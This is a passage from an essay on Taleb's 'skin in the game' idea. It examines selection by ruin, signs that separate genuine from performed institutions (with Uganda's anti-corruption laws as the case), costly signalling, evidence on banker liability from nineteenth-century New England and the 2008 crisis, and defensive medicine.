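Each surviving careful firm has 2.7 times its original capital, and each surviving reckless firm has 6.7 times. When ruin is common, too few reckless firms survive for their faster growth to matter. When ruin is rare, most of them survive and control more than two-thirds of the money.

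The reckless firms lose ground only if this quantity is lower for them than for the careful firms:

(1 − ruin rate) × (1 + growth rate)

When ruin is common, expected capital is multiplied each year by 0.99 for reckless firms and about 1.04 for careful ones. When ruin is rare, it is multiplied by about 1.09 for reckless firms and 1.05 for careful ones. If careful firms fail at 0.1% a year, reckless firms would have to fail at more than 4.6% a year, or about once in 22 years, before selection worked against them. When ruin is rare, the reckless firms' advantage also grows with time, and after fifty years their expected capital would be 87% of the total.

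Rescues have a similar effect. Suppose ruin is common, but the government saves half of all failing firms, careful and reckless alike, and keeps their capital intact. Reckless firms would then hold 50% of the surviving capital after twenty years instead of 27%.

Harm to other people does not affect which firms are removed. A firm whose collapse would cost the public a thousand times its own capital grows just as fast beforehand as a firm whose collapse would hurt only its owners, and it leaves the market no sooner. Selection by removal is therefore good at getting rid of people who fail often, and weakest against the rare, enormous losses that Taleb cares about most. He accepts that imbalances can build up until a system blows up and repairs itself that way, but adds the condition "if it survives", since a loss that destroys the whole population leaves nobody to select.

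Taleb and Sandis reply that their rule becomes "far more rigid" for systemic risks, where some people should never take certain decisions, whatever they stand to lose. Unlike removing people after they fail, a ban can work before the first disaster. But someone has to decide whom to exclude, and from which decisions, without a record of past failures to go on, and that person may have no skin in the game either.

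## How does the test separate a genuine institution from a performed one?

People who must decide whom to trust before a disaster happens have to go by what they can see. In a chapter of *Skin in the Game* called "Surgeons Should Not Look Like Surgeons", Taleb gives them a rule, using the example of a patient who must choose between two surgeons of equal rank at the same hospital. One has the manners and education of a surgeon in a Hollywood film, and the other looks like a butcher. Taleb would pick the second, because someone who looks so wrong for the job probably had to be better at it to reach the same rank.

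### What a surgeon's looks reveal

Suppose a city has 400 young surgeons. Half are skilled, and half look the part. Skill is unrelated to looks, so there are 100 surgeons in each of the four combinations. The hospitals promote them partly for their results and partly for the impression they make.

| | Skilled surgeons who win promotion | Unskilled surgeons who win promotion | Skilled share of the promoted group |
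|---|---|---|---|
| Look the part | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 75% |
| Don't look the part | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 92% |

A patient who knows only that both surgeons won promotion should follow Taleb's advice, provided the hospitals considered results when promoting them. If the hospitals had gone by appearance alone, promoting 60 of every 100 surgeons who look the part and 20 of every 100 who don't, half of each promoted group would be skilled and the patient would have no reason to prefer either surgeon. Taleb accepts this condition, writing in the book that the inference holds for people who have already had a fairly successful career in a field where contact with reality filters out the incompetent.

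Taleb's rule also works only if looking wrong hurt unskilled surgeons proportionally more than skilled ones, a condition he doesn't mention. If it had simply halved everyone's chances, the hospitals would have promoted 45 skilled and 15 unskilled surgeons who don't look the part, and the skilled share would be 75% in both groups. In his talk at Google, Taleb gave the two surgeons the same track record as well as the same rank. But a patient who can see a long record of results doesn't need to judge surgeons by their appearance, so the rule is mainly useful to people who can see the rank but not the record.

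Taleb reasons the same way about hiring. Among equally skilled candidates, he would choose the one with the least prestigious education. The website Farnam Street retells a story from Taleb's earlier book *Antifragile* about Joe Siegel, one of the most successful traders in "green lumber". Siegel thought "green" meant the wood was painted green, but it meant freshly cut. The man who told the story had elaborate theories about commodity prices and went bust. Siegel may have been lucky, as the bond trader Carlos was until 1998.

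Taleb expects most people to know the jargon and play the part without understanding the work when nothing filters them by results. He told the Google audience that restaurateurs and journalists give prizes to each other's favourite restaurants, and that most of the winners have closed. He gave no figures, and restaurants often close anyway. He contrasts these prizes with plumbing, where customers judge the plumber and can see whether the tap still drips.

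Taleb also thinks that things designed by people without skin in the game tend to grow complicated. Their rewards depend on how their work looks, and an elaborate proposal looks more expert than a simple one. He defines bureaucracy as a way of separating people from the consequences of their actions, so he would expect a lot of needless complication there. Complexity alone is weak evidence that people lack skin in the game, though, since surgery is inherently complicated and surgeons have a good deal to lose.

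The surgeon rule doesn't justify a preference for shabby institutions either, since a ministry with peeling paint may never have passed any filter. Appearance can't settle whether an institution is genuine or performed. It is genuine if its stated purpose determines what it does even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and performed if it keeps the outward form of that purpose while something else determines its conduct.

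### Form without function

Sociologists had a theory of outward form long before Taleb. Researchers kept finding that organizations broke their own rules and failed to carry out their own decisions, yet formal organization went on spreading. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that it spread because organizations adopt the departments and procedures that society considers proper. These bring legitimacy, which brings money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures help with the work. A company puts up No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. It commissions economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads or believes, and if its plans fail, the managers can show investors that they followed prudent procedures.

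Proper procedures often get in the way of the work. An organization that enforced them strictly would expose how badly they fit, but it would lose legitimacy if it dropped them. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations avoid this choice by decoupling, or keeping the official structure for show while staff work in whatever way is practical. Managers leave the work to professionals and keep the goals vague. Hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with it because they also find it easier to accept credentials at face value.

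Institutions are most likely to survive by looking legitimate where their results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car and a court can rule it defective, but it is harder to show that a school has educated a graduate badly. Selection by removal then favours schools and agencies that look legitimate, which is not the result Taleb hopes for.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought that staff who keep up appearances also commit themselves to making the actual work succeed, and they declined to say whether decoupled organizations do more good or harm. A hospital may cure more patients because its doctors ignore a bad manual. Decoupling therefore makes an institution performed only if something other than its purpose governs the actual work. Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples and left the research they proposed to others.

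*Cargo Cult Science*, the physicist Richard Feynman's 1974 graduation address at Caltech, contains the best-known image of form without function. It describes South Sea islanders who had seen planes bring goods during the Second World War and wanted the planes to return. They laid out runways, lit fires along the sides and put a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. They copied the form perfectly, but no planes landed.

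Feynman thought much research in education and psychology was like this. It lacked what he called scientific integrity, the habit of reporting everything that might show one's conclusion to be wrong. His example was a 1937 experiment by a man named Young, who tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats went to the door where they had last found food. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally discovered that they recognized the sound of the floor, and he fooled them by laying the corridor in sand. According to Feynman, later researchers went on running rats in the old way and never mentioned Young. They used the equipment and statistics of science but left out the checks that could have shown their results to be meaningless.

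Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low, and the values that later physicists published rose gradually instead of moving straight to the correct one. They searched harder for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his. The error was corrected because other people could repeat the experiment.

The islanders were sincere, and they went without cargo when the planes failed to come. But the managers in Meyer and Rowan's theory can do well without any planes if donors or taxpayers pay for the runway itself.

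Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, found that situation in foreign aid. They asked how poor countries and their donors could pursue "development" for so long yet build so little ability to administer anything. Part of their answer is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward forms of states that work and so hides its own dysfunction. A government can keep this up for a long time if donors reward it for adopting best practice and do not check what happens afterwards.

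### Uganda's anti-corruption laws

Uganda is an unusually clear example because the non-profit group Global Integrity has scored its laws and their enforcement separately. Norah Mallaney, writing for the group shortly before its 2009 report, said Uganda's laws scored 99.6 out of 100, the highest score the group had ever seen. Enforcement scored below the global median, and the difference, which the group calls the implementation gap, was the widest of any country. The laws were more exceptional than the enforcement, since half the countries in any ranking fall below the median.

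Uganda, for example, required political parties and elected officials to disclose their assets, but Mallaney reported that the authorities typically did not collect the disclosures and rarely audited them. The election commission lacked the power to pursue the governing party, and opposition parties did not want to upset their corporate sponsors.

In its comparison of Uganda with Ghana, Global Integrity gave Uganda's laws a perfect score for 2009 but called its enforcement scores deplorable. Uganda's gap between law and enforcement was wider than Rwanda's gap of 20 points, which the group called sizable. Its explanation was that countries dependent on aid had become good at designing laws and agencies to satisfy donors. Ghana's anti-corruption laws were also flawless, but its enforcement was much stronger, so a donor who read only the statutes could not have told the two countries apart.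 Uganda still had the higher overall score. Global Integrity attributed this to the index mixing laws with practice, but that can't be the whole reason if Ghana's laws were just as good, so some other part of the scorecard must have favoured Uganda.

In *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda*, Andrews and Bategeka (2013) found the same pattern across much of the government. In the 2000s Uganda passed an Inspectorate of Government Act, a Leadership Code Act, an Anti-Corruption Act and one of the most advanced procurement laws in the world. Its laws and formal processes for public finance met 70% of the requirements in a standard international assessment. Since 1990 it had worked with the World Bank on at least 20 administrative and civil service reform projects and 14 on public finance, among others. Evaluators rated over two-thirds of the projects they examined as satisfactory.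 Yet officials largely left the new anti-corruption laws unused, and corruption remained a major problem.

Matt Andrews and Lawrence Bategeka thought Uganda's reforms were at least partly genuine. The country cut its civil service from about 320,000 people to about 160,000 by 1998, and public wages improved. They also quoted the head of the Uganda Management Institute, who said in 2008 that reformers were already asking what their work had achieved. *Squared Pegs in Round Holes* (2025) calls Uganda's set of integrity measures one of the most comprehensive in Africa, but reports that corruption indicators have barely improved since 1986.

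### Costly signals

A donor who can't rely on a government's statutes needs to see it do something it would do only if it meant what it said. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how such an act can work. Suppose employers would pay 2 to a worker they knew was able and 1 to a worker they knew was less able, but they can't observe ability. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5, because the able find study easier. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone with 1.5 units of education, an able worker will enrol, spending 0.75 to gain 1, but a less able worker won't, because the same education would cost 1.5. Employers can then tell the two apart, even if the education taught the workers nothing useful.

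The signal works because of this condition:

cost to the uncommitted > reward > cost to the committed

Passing an anti-corruption law doesn't show that an institution is genuine, because a government can easily pass a law it doesn't intend to use. Prosecuting the ruling party's own financiers might show it. Suppose prosecution would cost an honest government the equivalent of $30 million in lost support, and a corrupt one $80 million, because its leaders would also lose their bribes. An offer of $50 million in aid in return for prosecution would persuade only the honest government. If the donor offered $100 million, both would prosecute and the donor would learn nothing about their intentions, although some guilty people would still go to prison.

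Taleb also uses the idea of a costly signal, comparing risk-taking to a peacock's tail, a useless burden that only a fit bird can carry. This is consistent with his advice about surgeons, even though a tail is all show. A heavy tail is harder on a sick peacock than on a healthy one, whereas a good suit costs a bad surgeon no more than it costs a good surgeon. He scorns hotels that ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels saves the hotel money on laundry, so the request is no evidence either way about whether the hotel cares about the planet.

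*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of costly signal: tied hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. The paper is about artificial intelligence policy, but the four kinds come from the study of international relations. They differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on keeping the promise. The examples below imagine a government that has promised to set up an anti-corruption court.

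| | Sender pays whether or not it keeps the promise | Final cost depends on whether it keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Pays at the start | **Sunk cost:** it builds and equips the courthouse | **Reducible cost:** it pays a deposit, and gets it back in stages as the court hears cases |
| Pays later | **Installment cost:** it binds itself to pay independent auditors every year | **Tied hands:** the minister publicly promises to resign if the court hears no cases within a year |

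A promise that ties a minister's hands comes closest to skin in the game, because the minister loses something only if the promise fails. A sunk cost, such as the money spent on a courthouse, is evidence of what the government intended when it spent the money. But it gives nobody a reason to carry on afterwards, because the courthouse costs the same if it stands empty. If a foreign donor paid for the courthouse, it is not a sunk cost for the government.

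*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) reports experiments on how believable each kind of costly signal is. All four kinds made a sender more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when the cost was low. These experiments measured what observers believed, not whether they were right. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested both senders and receivers in three experiments. Senders randomly assigned a strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information, but receivers yielded less than senders expected. Imbrie and colleagues consider signals necessary but likewise warn that officials can misread them if they lack the context to judge them.

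### Five questions

These ideas can be turned into a procedure for examining an institution:

1. **What does the institution say it is for?** The answer should be narrow enough to check. "Fighting corruption" is too vague, but "collecting and auditing officials' asset disclosures" will do.
2. **Who decides?** These are the people who can change what happens, and an organization chart may not list them.
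3. **What do they lose if it fails?** Money, jobs, reputation and liberty all count, and so does anything they would gain from failure.
4. **Has keeping to the purpose ever been costly?** The useful occasions are those on which the deciders would have been better off abandoning it.
5. **What did they do then?**

How the deciders acted when keeping to the institution's purpose required a sacrifice is direct evidence of their conduct, while what they stand to lose only helps to predict it. A few such occasions can outweigh years of routine. Suppose a genuine institution keeps to its purpose on 80% of these hard occasions and a performed one on 20%, while both do so on 95% of easy ones. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely learns nothing from ten successes on easy occasions. One success on a hard occasion raises the probability that the institution is genuine from 50% to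 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. If the first hard occasion is a failure instead, the probability falls from 50% to 20%. The observer should find the hard occasions independently, since an institution that supplies its own list will probably leave out the failures.

For Uganda around 2009, the stated purpose could be to make politicians disclose their assets and to check the disclosures. It is harder to say who decided. The election commission had the formal task but not the power to act against the governing party. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Informal Governance and Corruption* (2019) describes informal government in Uganda as a system of personalised power, which suggests that the leaders and those close to them made the decisions.

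These people had little to lose if disclosure failed. Donors had rewarded the laws, and a working system of audits might have exposed the politicians themselves. They had somewhat more to lose once the American aid agency USAID began to look at whether governments carried out their reforms. On paper, Uganda also gave its officials something to lose. Andrews and Bategeka report that by the end of 2010 all senior officials, all hospital directors and 92% of head teachers were on performance contracts. But such a contract puts an official at risk only if somebody acts on missed targets, so officials can appear to have skin in the game when they don't.

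Keeping to the purpose of asset disclosure in Uganda would have been politically risky whenever an audit threatened the governing party or its financiers, and the authorities mostly did not collect the disclosures. On this evidence, asset disclosure there was a performed institution. This conclusion doesn't apply to the whole state. Halving the civil service must have angered many people, and the government did it anyway, which is good evidence that it meant to shrink the payroll.

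### Competence and expensive rituals

Exposure to loss gives people a motive, but it doesn't make them able to do the job. Training Ugandan procurement officials in transparency rules multiplied the number of records they published several times over, while the prospect of a public award raised compliance only slightly. An award is a possible gain and not a loss, so this is not a direct test of skin in the game. Still, it suggests that many of the officials had been failing because they didn't know how to comply. Pritchett and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call premature load bearing. Donors and governments routinely expect far too much of a new system, and undermine it before it has had time to learn. An agency may therefore fail a costly test even though its leaders are sincere, and before calling it performed an observer should ask whether it had the staff, money and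 legal powers to pass. (There are also institutions that work because the people who decide have no personal stake in the result.)

The test can't show whether an institution is genuine if doing its job has never required a sacrifice. A deposit insurer that has never faced a bank run may be excellent or useless, and its accounts will look much the same either way.

Costs can also mislead in the other direction, because a ritual can be expensive. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a university that hires a Nobel laureate. The appointment may bring grants and better students, but the university gets less teaching per dollar. A bus company may have to run routes whether or not anyone rides them. An institution can spend a great deal to look right, and the expense shows only that it values something, possibly the approval of observers. Effort or spending that brings no recognition is better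 evidence. Young's work on the rats must have been tedious, and by Feynman's account it did not even earn him a citation.

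## Do bankers who bear losses run safer banks?

Taleb's argument predicts that bankers who must pay when their banks fail will take less risk. Comparing today's bankers with each other is a poor test because nearly all of them have limited liability, so they can lose what they have put into the bank but not their houses or savings. Comparing the present with the past isn't much better. Wall Street's investment banks used to be partnerships whose owners were liable for all the firm's debts. They became much riskier after selling shares to the public in the 1980s, but governments were loosening financial regulation at the same time. A fair test would compare bankers in the same place and period, under the same regulator, who differ in how much they could lose. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies such a group in nineteenth-century New England, where a banker's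 exposure depended on when he married.

### Bankers and their wives' money

Shareholders in America's national banks then had double liability. If a bank failed and could not repay its depositors, the federal regulator could demand more money from each shareholder, up to the amount originally paid in for the shares. A bank's president was often its most prominent shareholder. Among about 100 presidents whose holdings are known, the average stake was 20% of the bank and the median was 12%. Presidents earned a flat salary with no bonus. Deposits were uninsured, and no bank was big enough to expect a rescue.

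Under the old common law, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property when they married, so his creditors could seize it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that shielded a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for new marriages. A Massachusetts bank president who married in 1854 was therefore risking nearly everything his household owned, while one who married in 1856 was risking only his own property.

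Koudijs and colleagues searched marriage records and the census for the 687 men who ran New England's national banks between 1867 and 1873, and found 546. About a quarter were protected because they had married after their state's law. The researchers compared protected and unprotected presidents in the same county, and in some tests also matched them by age and age at first marriage. These comparisons were possible because the states had passed their laws at different times and some presidents had remarried after a wife's death. Of the protected presidents, 45% had married more than once, compared with 11% of the others.

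| | Banks with protected presidents, compared with others in the same county | Average bank |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per dollar of capital, 1867–73 | 9 cents more | $1.34 |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, at their peak after 1873* | 4.1 points more | 6% |
| Mortgages, at their peak after 1873* | 3.3 points more | 4% |
| Total profit, 1873–78, as a share of 1873 capital | 4 points less | 26% |
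| Change in deposits, 1873–78 | 12% lower | +1% |
| Change in loans, 1873–78 | 8% lower | −10% |

*As a share of the bank's loans in 1873.

The first row measures leverage, or how much a bank borrows relative to its owners' money. Protected presidents borrowed more from depositors for each dollar of capital. Before 1873, they had no more overdue loans than other presidents, but they wrote off fewer of them. Writing off a bad loan usually forced a bank to cut its dividend, so a president who wanted to keep receiving dividends could renew the loan and hope the borrower would repay it. The second and third rows cover lending that broke the rules. National banks could not lend more than 10% of their capital to one person on personal security, and could not lend against land at all, except as extra security for an existing debt. Many such loans came to light only after the panic of 1873, when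 examiners looked more closely. In the published version of the study, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) call some of the lending fraudulent.

A long depression followed the panic, and by 1878 the dollar value of industrial production had fallen by more than a third. The banks of protected presidents lost about 7% more of their deposits almost immediately, so depositors seem to have guessed which banks were in danger. The difference in profit, the least certain figure in the table, appeared only in 1877, when banks began to write off bad debts in earnest.

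The effects on leverage and losses were largest where the wife came from a richer family than her husband. This is good evidence that shielding the wife's money itself changed the bankers' behaviour, since the law should have had little effect where there was little money to shield. The measure of family wealth is rough, though, because it is the average value of land that people with the same surname and state of birth reported in 1850.

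Elijah Drew's case shows how the protection worked. He founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned 451 of its 3,000 shares. His second wife, Hannah, whom he had married just after the Massachusetts law, inherited $250,000 in 1873. Drew made large loans that turned out to depend on land speculation in Texas, gave borrowers new loans to replace those they couldn't repay, and ignored an examiner who advised him to stop paying dividends. The bank collapsed in 1877. The regulator claimed $140,000 from Drew and recovered nothing, because his main asset was a hotel worth $266,000 with debts of $380,000. Hannah had promised to support the bank, but she withdrew the promise when she learned the size of the losses, and then claimed some of her husband's remaining assets.

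Risky lending sometimes turned out well. Edwin McNeil, another protected president, broke the rules by lending most of his Connecticut bank's money to a local railway. The railway did well, and McNeil collected high dividends on his 750 shares throughout the depression.

### How far to trust the New England result

Protected presidents were about ten years younger on average, and younger bankers may be bolder. Matching by age reduces the difference in leverage from 9 cents to 7, so age explains some of the difference but not most of it. Riskier banks might also have preferred to hire protected men. Koudijs and colleagues looked at 142 changes of president and found that more heavily indebted banks were slightly more likely to appoint a protected president, but this could be chance. Future bankers also don't seem to have delayed their weddings to get the law's protection. The strictest test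 compares the same bank under successive presidents. Leverage still rose under protected presidents, but by only 4.5 cents, and this estimate is less certain because there were few changes to study.

The threat was also weaker in practice than on paper. In the 1870s the regulator demanded $6.8 million from the shareholders of failed banks and collected 41% of it. The researchers estimate that a failure would have endangered the wife's property in only about 55% of cases, assuming that wives owned half of each household's wealth. A stricter rule might therefore have had a larger effect, though the study can't show how much larger.

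Safer banks could still be bad for the economy if their presidents turned away good but risky businesses. To check, Koudijs and colleagues used census records of 912 manufacturers in 1870 to see which had steam engines, a costly new technology that usually required credit. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have one, but the share of that capital controlled by protected presidents made no difference. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. They could not separate the effect of banks from that of towns, and a cautious banker might have refused many good projects that didn't involve steam.

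Some of the earlier research they cite had similar findings. In an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, loan officers who bore more of the losses screened borrowers more carefully and chose safer loans, although the lending was hypothetical. Schoenherr found that Korean managers took more risk after a change in the law let them keep their jobs when their firms went bankrupt.

### The chief executives of 2008

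The best-known evidence against Taleb comes from the financial crisis. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) asked whether American banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives had more of their own money in the bank. For the chief executive of each of 95 large banks at the end of 2006, they calculated how much he would gain or lose if the bank's share price moved by 1%. The average was $1.1 million. The median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his pay for the year, so by the usual standard of corporate governance they had a great deal of skin in the game.

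The banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did worse. A dollar stake one standard deviation higher, which is a large but not extreme difference, was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007–08 and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) 10.5 points lower in 2008. Options and cash bonuses, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no such association with poor results.

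The chief executives had not seen the crash coming, or at least had not acted on it. In the 2009 version of the paper, Fahlenbrach and Stulz traced the share dealings of 80 of them and found that more than three-quarters reported selling no shares between the end of 2006 and the end of 2008, apart from sales linked to options. They also looked for contracts that would have insured the executives' holdings and found none. The executives lost an average of $31.5 million each. The median loss was $5.1 million, about twice the median annual pay, excluding losses on options.

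Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded in 2009 that incentives "cannot be blamed for the credit crisis", which is a stronger claim than their results support. The negative relationship holds for the dollar value of the stake. When they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank, its relationship with share returns could not be distinguished from chance, and simple comparisons of portfolios of high-stake and low-stake banks were also inconclusive. All the banks went through the same crisis, so this is in some ways a single observation of a rare event. Nobody assigned the stakes at random, whereas the marriage laws roughly did. Much of the chief executives' wealth was in shares and options they were free to sell. Those who kept the most may have been the most confident in their banks, and that confidence could also have led them to take more risk. Malmendier and Tate's overconfident chief executives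 fit this pattern.

### The money already taken out

Critics objected that the losses of 2008 leave out the money executives had already taken out of their banks. When the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed that year, press commentators cited their chief executives' losses, more than $900 million each on paper from the peak, as proof that bad incentives weren't to blame. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that from 2000 to 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman took out about $1 billion. Neither bank could reclaim any of the bonuses. Even after subtracting the initial value of the executives' shares and options, Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that the Bear Stearns team came out more than $650 million ahead and the Lehman team more than $400 million ahead.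 Anyone who held the banks' shares throughout lost most of their money.

*Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) extended the count to the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial institutions. It compared the cash they had received from salary, bonuses and net share sales with what they lost on their shares in 2008. The result depends on the date from which the cash is counted.

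| Counting from | Cash received by the end of 2008 | Lost on shares in 2008 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $2,662 million | $2,013 million | +$649 million |
| 2002 | $2,065 million | $2,013 million | +$52 million |
| 2004 | $1,601 million | $2,013 million | −$412 million |

Bhagat and Bolton prefer to start counting in 2000, because banks began to issue many more securities backed by subprime loans around then. But much of the money from the early years came from ordinary business, and some of the share sales only turned existing wealth into cash. The baseline matters as much as the starting year. Bhagat and Bolton subtract what Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, lost in 2008, and calculate a net loss of $311 million. Bebchuk and colleagues instead subtract what he had in 2000, and calculate a net gain of about $222 million. Neither account includes what he would have made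 by running a safer bank, which is the figure needed to settle the question.

The critics do establish that the chief executives could profit from bad risks, as in the Bob Rubin trade but with shares instead of bonuses. Bhagat and Bolton give the example of a trading strategy with six equally likely results each year. Five are gains of $500 million and the sixth is a loss of $5 billion, so the bank loses $417 million a year on average. If investors believe the worst result is a loss of only $1 billion, they will expect an average gain of $250 million and bid up the shares. A chief executive who knows the true size of the loss has a 40% chance of getting through five years without it, and can sell shares at the higher price during that time.

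Many chief executives sold their shares steadily. At the 14 giants, the median chief executive's net sales from 2000 to 2008 equalled 60% of his initial holdings. The figure was 4% at 37 smaller lenders that neither sought nor received government capital in the crisis. Those lenders also gave their shareholders better returns, wrote off less and stayed further from insolvency. This seems to contradict Fahlenbrach and Stulz, who found that banks did worse where the boss had more at stake. But the 37 lenders were far smaller than the giants, and choosing banks that needed no rescue guarantees a fairly healthy group. Bhagat and Bolton first wrote that incentives "led to" excessive risk-taking, but the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014), says only that the two "are correlated".

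Bebchuk and colleagues grant that the executives would have made far more if their banks had survived, and that people who saw no danger would have behaved the same way whatever their incentives. They claim only that the executives had a reason to take excessive risks, and the evidence supports that.

### What a share does not expose

The results may conflict because shares and personal liability expose a banker to different losses. Suppose a bank with $100 million of assets can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million, for an average loss of $5 million. The table shows what the bet is worth to the bank's owners, assuming that depositors don't demand extra interest for the added risk.

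| Owners' capital | Liability | Owners' gain if the bet succeeds | Owners' loss if it fails | Average result for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | Limited | $10 million | $7 million | +$1.5 million |
| $7 million | Double | $10 million | $14 million | −$2 million |
| $47 million | Limited | $10 million | $20 million | −$5 million |

The first row roughly matches an American bank in 2006, and the capital in the last row is about the New England average in 1873. Owners of the first bank gain from the bet because depositors, or whoever insures them, bear $13 million of the loss. Giving the chief executive more shares in that bank makes him more eager to take the bet. Shares align his interests with those of the other shareholders, which can conflict with everyone else's when a bank has so little capital. The New England laws instead changed how much of the depositors' loss a president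 might have to cover.

Evidence from the panic of 1893 fits this explanation. Koudijs and colleagues cite research by Carlson and Calomiris showing that banks were less likely to fail in that panic if their managers owned more of the shares. But in 2008, banks whose managers owned more tended to fail more often. Koudijs and colleagues suggest that the lower leverage and double liability of the 1890s may explain the difference.

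Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that bankers with more options did worse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that open-ended gains drove bankers to take risks, because an option gives its holder a share of any rise in price and none of the fall below a set level. Part of the reason may be that only 12% of the options granted before 2007 would have been worthless if exercised at the end of 2006. The rest had gained value and could lose it again, so they worked much like shares.

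The New England study also bears on the critics' figures, because money that a chief executive has already taken out of his bank is as safe from its creditors as Hannah Drew's inheritance was. Protection mattered most in New England when the wife was rich, which suggests that a banker with $500 million in cash outside the bank needs more exposure to its losses than one with nothing else. Koudijs and colleagues likewise argue that bankers with ample protected wealth should bear more of the losses.

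### Losses that nobody expects

The other explanation is that losses can't deter people who don't expect them. The chief executives of 2008 fit this description well, which makes them more likely fools than crooks in Taleb and Sandis's terms. They mostly kept shares they could have sold, and no bank in the sample had made a loss in 2006 that might have led them to expect trouble.

This doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because exposure mattered in New England even though the depression surprised people there too. The examiner who wound up Drew's bank wrote that "no-one anticipated the very hard times that followed". Yet the presidents with more to lose were already borrowing less in the years before the panic. To be careful, they only had to think that a serious loss was possible, and in such an unstable economy, most bankers probably did.

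Some of the protected presidents also knew more than they admitted. A banker who renews a bad loan to keep paying dividends usually knows the loan is bad. Liability could restrain such conduct even if it did nothing to reduce honest mistakes.

Unexpected losses also can't explain why the banks with the largest stakes did worse. If nobody expected a loss, the size of the stake should have had no effect. If the negative result is real, it needs another explanation, such as confident people keeping more shares, or shares rewarding risks that other people would pay for. The data from 2008 can't distinguish between these two explanations. The New England evidence is stronger because the law changed the bankers' exposure regardless of how they felt about their banks. It supports Taleb's claim for personal liability, but not for the shareholdings that are usually treated as skin in the game.

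Bhagat and Bolton would make bank executives keep their shares until two to four years after they leave. That would stop executives from selling before losses appear, but they could still lose no more than the value of the shares. They also recognize that shares stop motivating executives as a bank's capital approaches zero, so they want large banks to cut debt from about 95% of their funding to about 47%. In 1873, the average New England bank got about 53% of its funding from debt.

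## When does bearing the cost of error make decisions worse?

New England's bankers took fewer risks when they had more to lose. American doctors also become more cautious when patients can sue them, but their caution costs money and may not make anyone healthier. Defensive medicine, which is care that a doctor orders mainly for fear of a lawsuit, is hard to measure because nearly every American patient can sue.

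Soldiers are an exception because, since a 1950 Supreme Court ruling, members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. If a military doctor on a base treats a soldier negligently, the soldier cannot sue, but the soldier's husband or wife could sue if they were the patient. Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), a critical account by an advocacy law firm, puts the number of people on active duty at about 1.33 million.

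In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber estimated how doctors behave when nobody can sue them. Soldiers cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals but can sue over treatment in civilian ones, while their relatives can sue in both. Comparing only soldiers treated on and off base would not isolate the effect of immunity, because military hospitals may be cheaper for other reasons. Suppose a soldier's stay costs $10,000 in a civilian hospital and $9,000 on base, while a relative's stay costs $10,000 and $9,500. Immunity cannot explain the relatives' $500 difference, so subtracting it from the soldiers' $1,000 difference leaves $500 as the estimated effect of immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many soldiers into civilian hospitals where they could sue.

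Both methods gave similar results. Immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the research. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers found no evidence that patients who could not sue were more likely to die or return to hospital.

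In the earlier version, Frakes and Gruber called fear of lawsuits "a key determinant" of how Americans are treated. In the published version, they claimed only "suggestive evidence". Soldiers are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more often salaried, so they may earn nothing extra for ordering a test. A missed diagnosis can take many years to kill a young person, so the study can't rule out the rare, late harm that would worry Taleb most.

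Taleb can reply that a lawsuit exposes the doctor to the wrong loss. Suppose a $500 test would detect an illness that one patient in 10,000 has, and that detecting it is worth $1 million to that patient. The test is then worth $100 on average, which is less than it costs. But if missing the illness would cost the doctor $50,000, ordering the test saves him $5 on average and costs him nothing, because the patient or an insurer pays for it. A heavier penalty would give him more reason to order it. He would refuse only if he also bore enough of the cost of needless tests.

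The reply explains the waste well, but it is awkward for Taleb to make. He says the right to sue restores some of a seller's exposure, so he can't count lawsuits as skin in the game only when they work. Doctors can't share their patients' illnesses, so in medicine the practical choice is mostly between imperfect penalties.

### Answering for results

Exposure can also affect how people think. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people who must answer for something they can no longer change put most of their mental effort into reasons why they were right and their critics wrong, and become more extreme and rigid. Others, he said, move towards the views of whoever is judging them, then return to their earlier views when the audience leaves.

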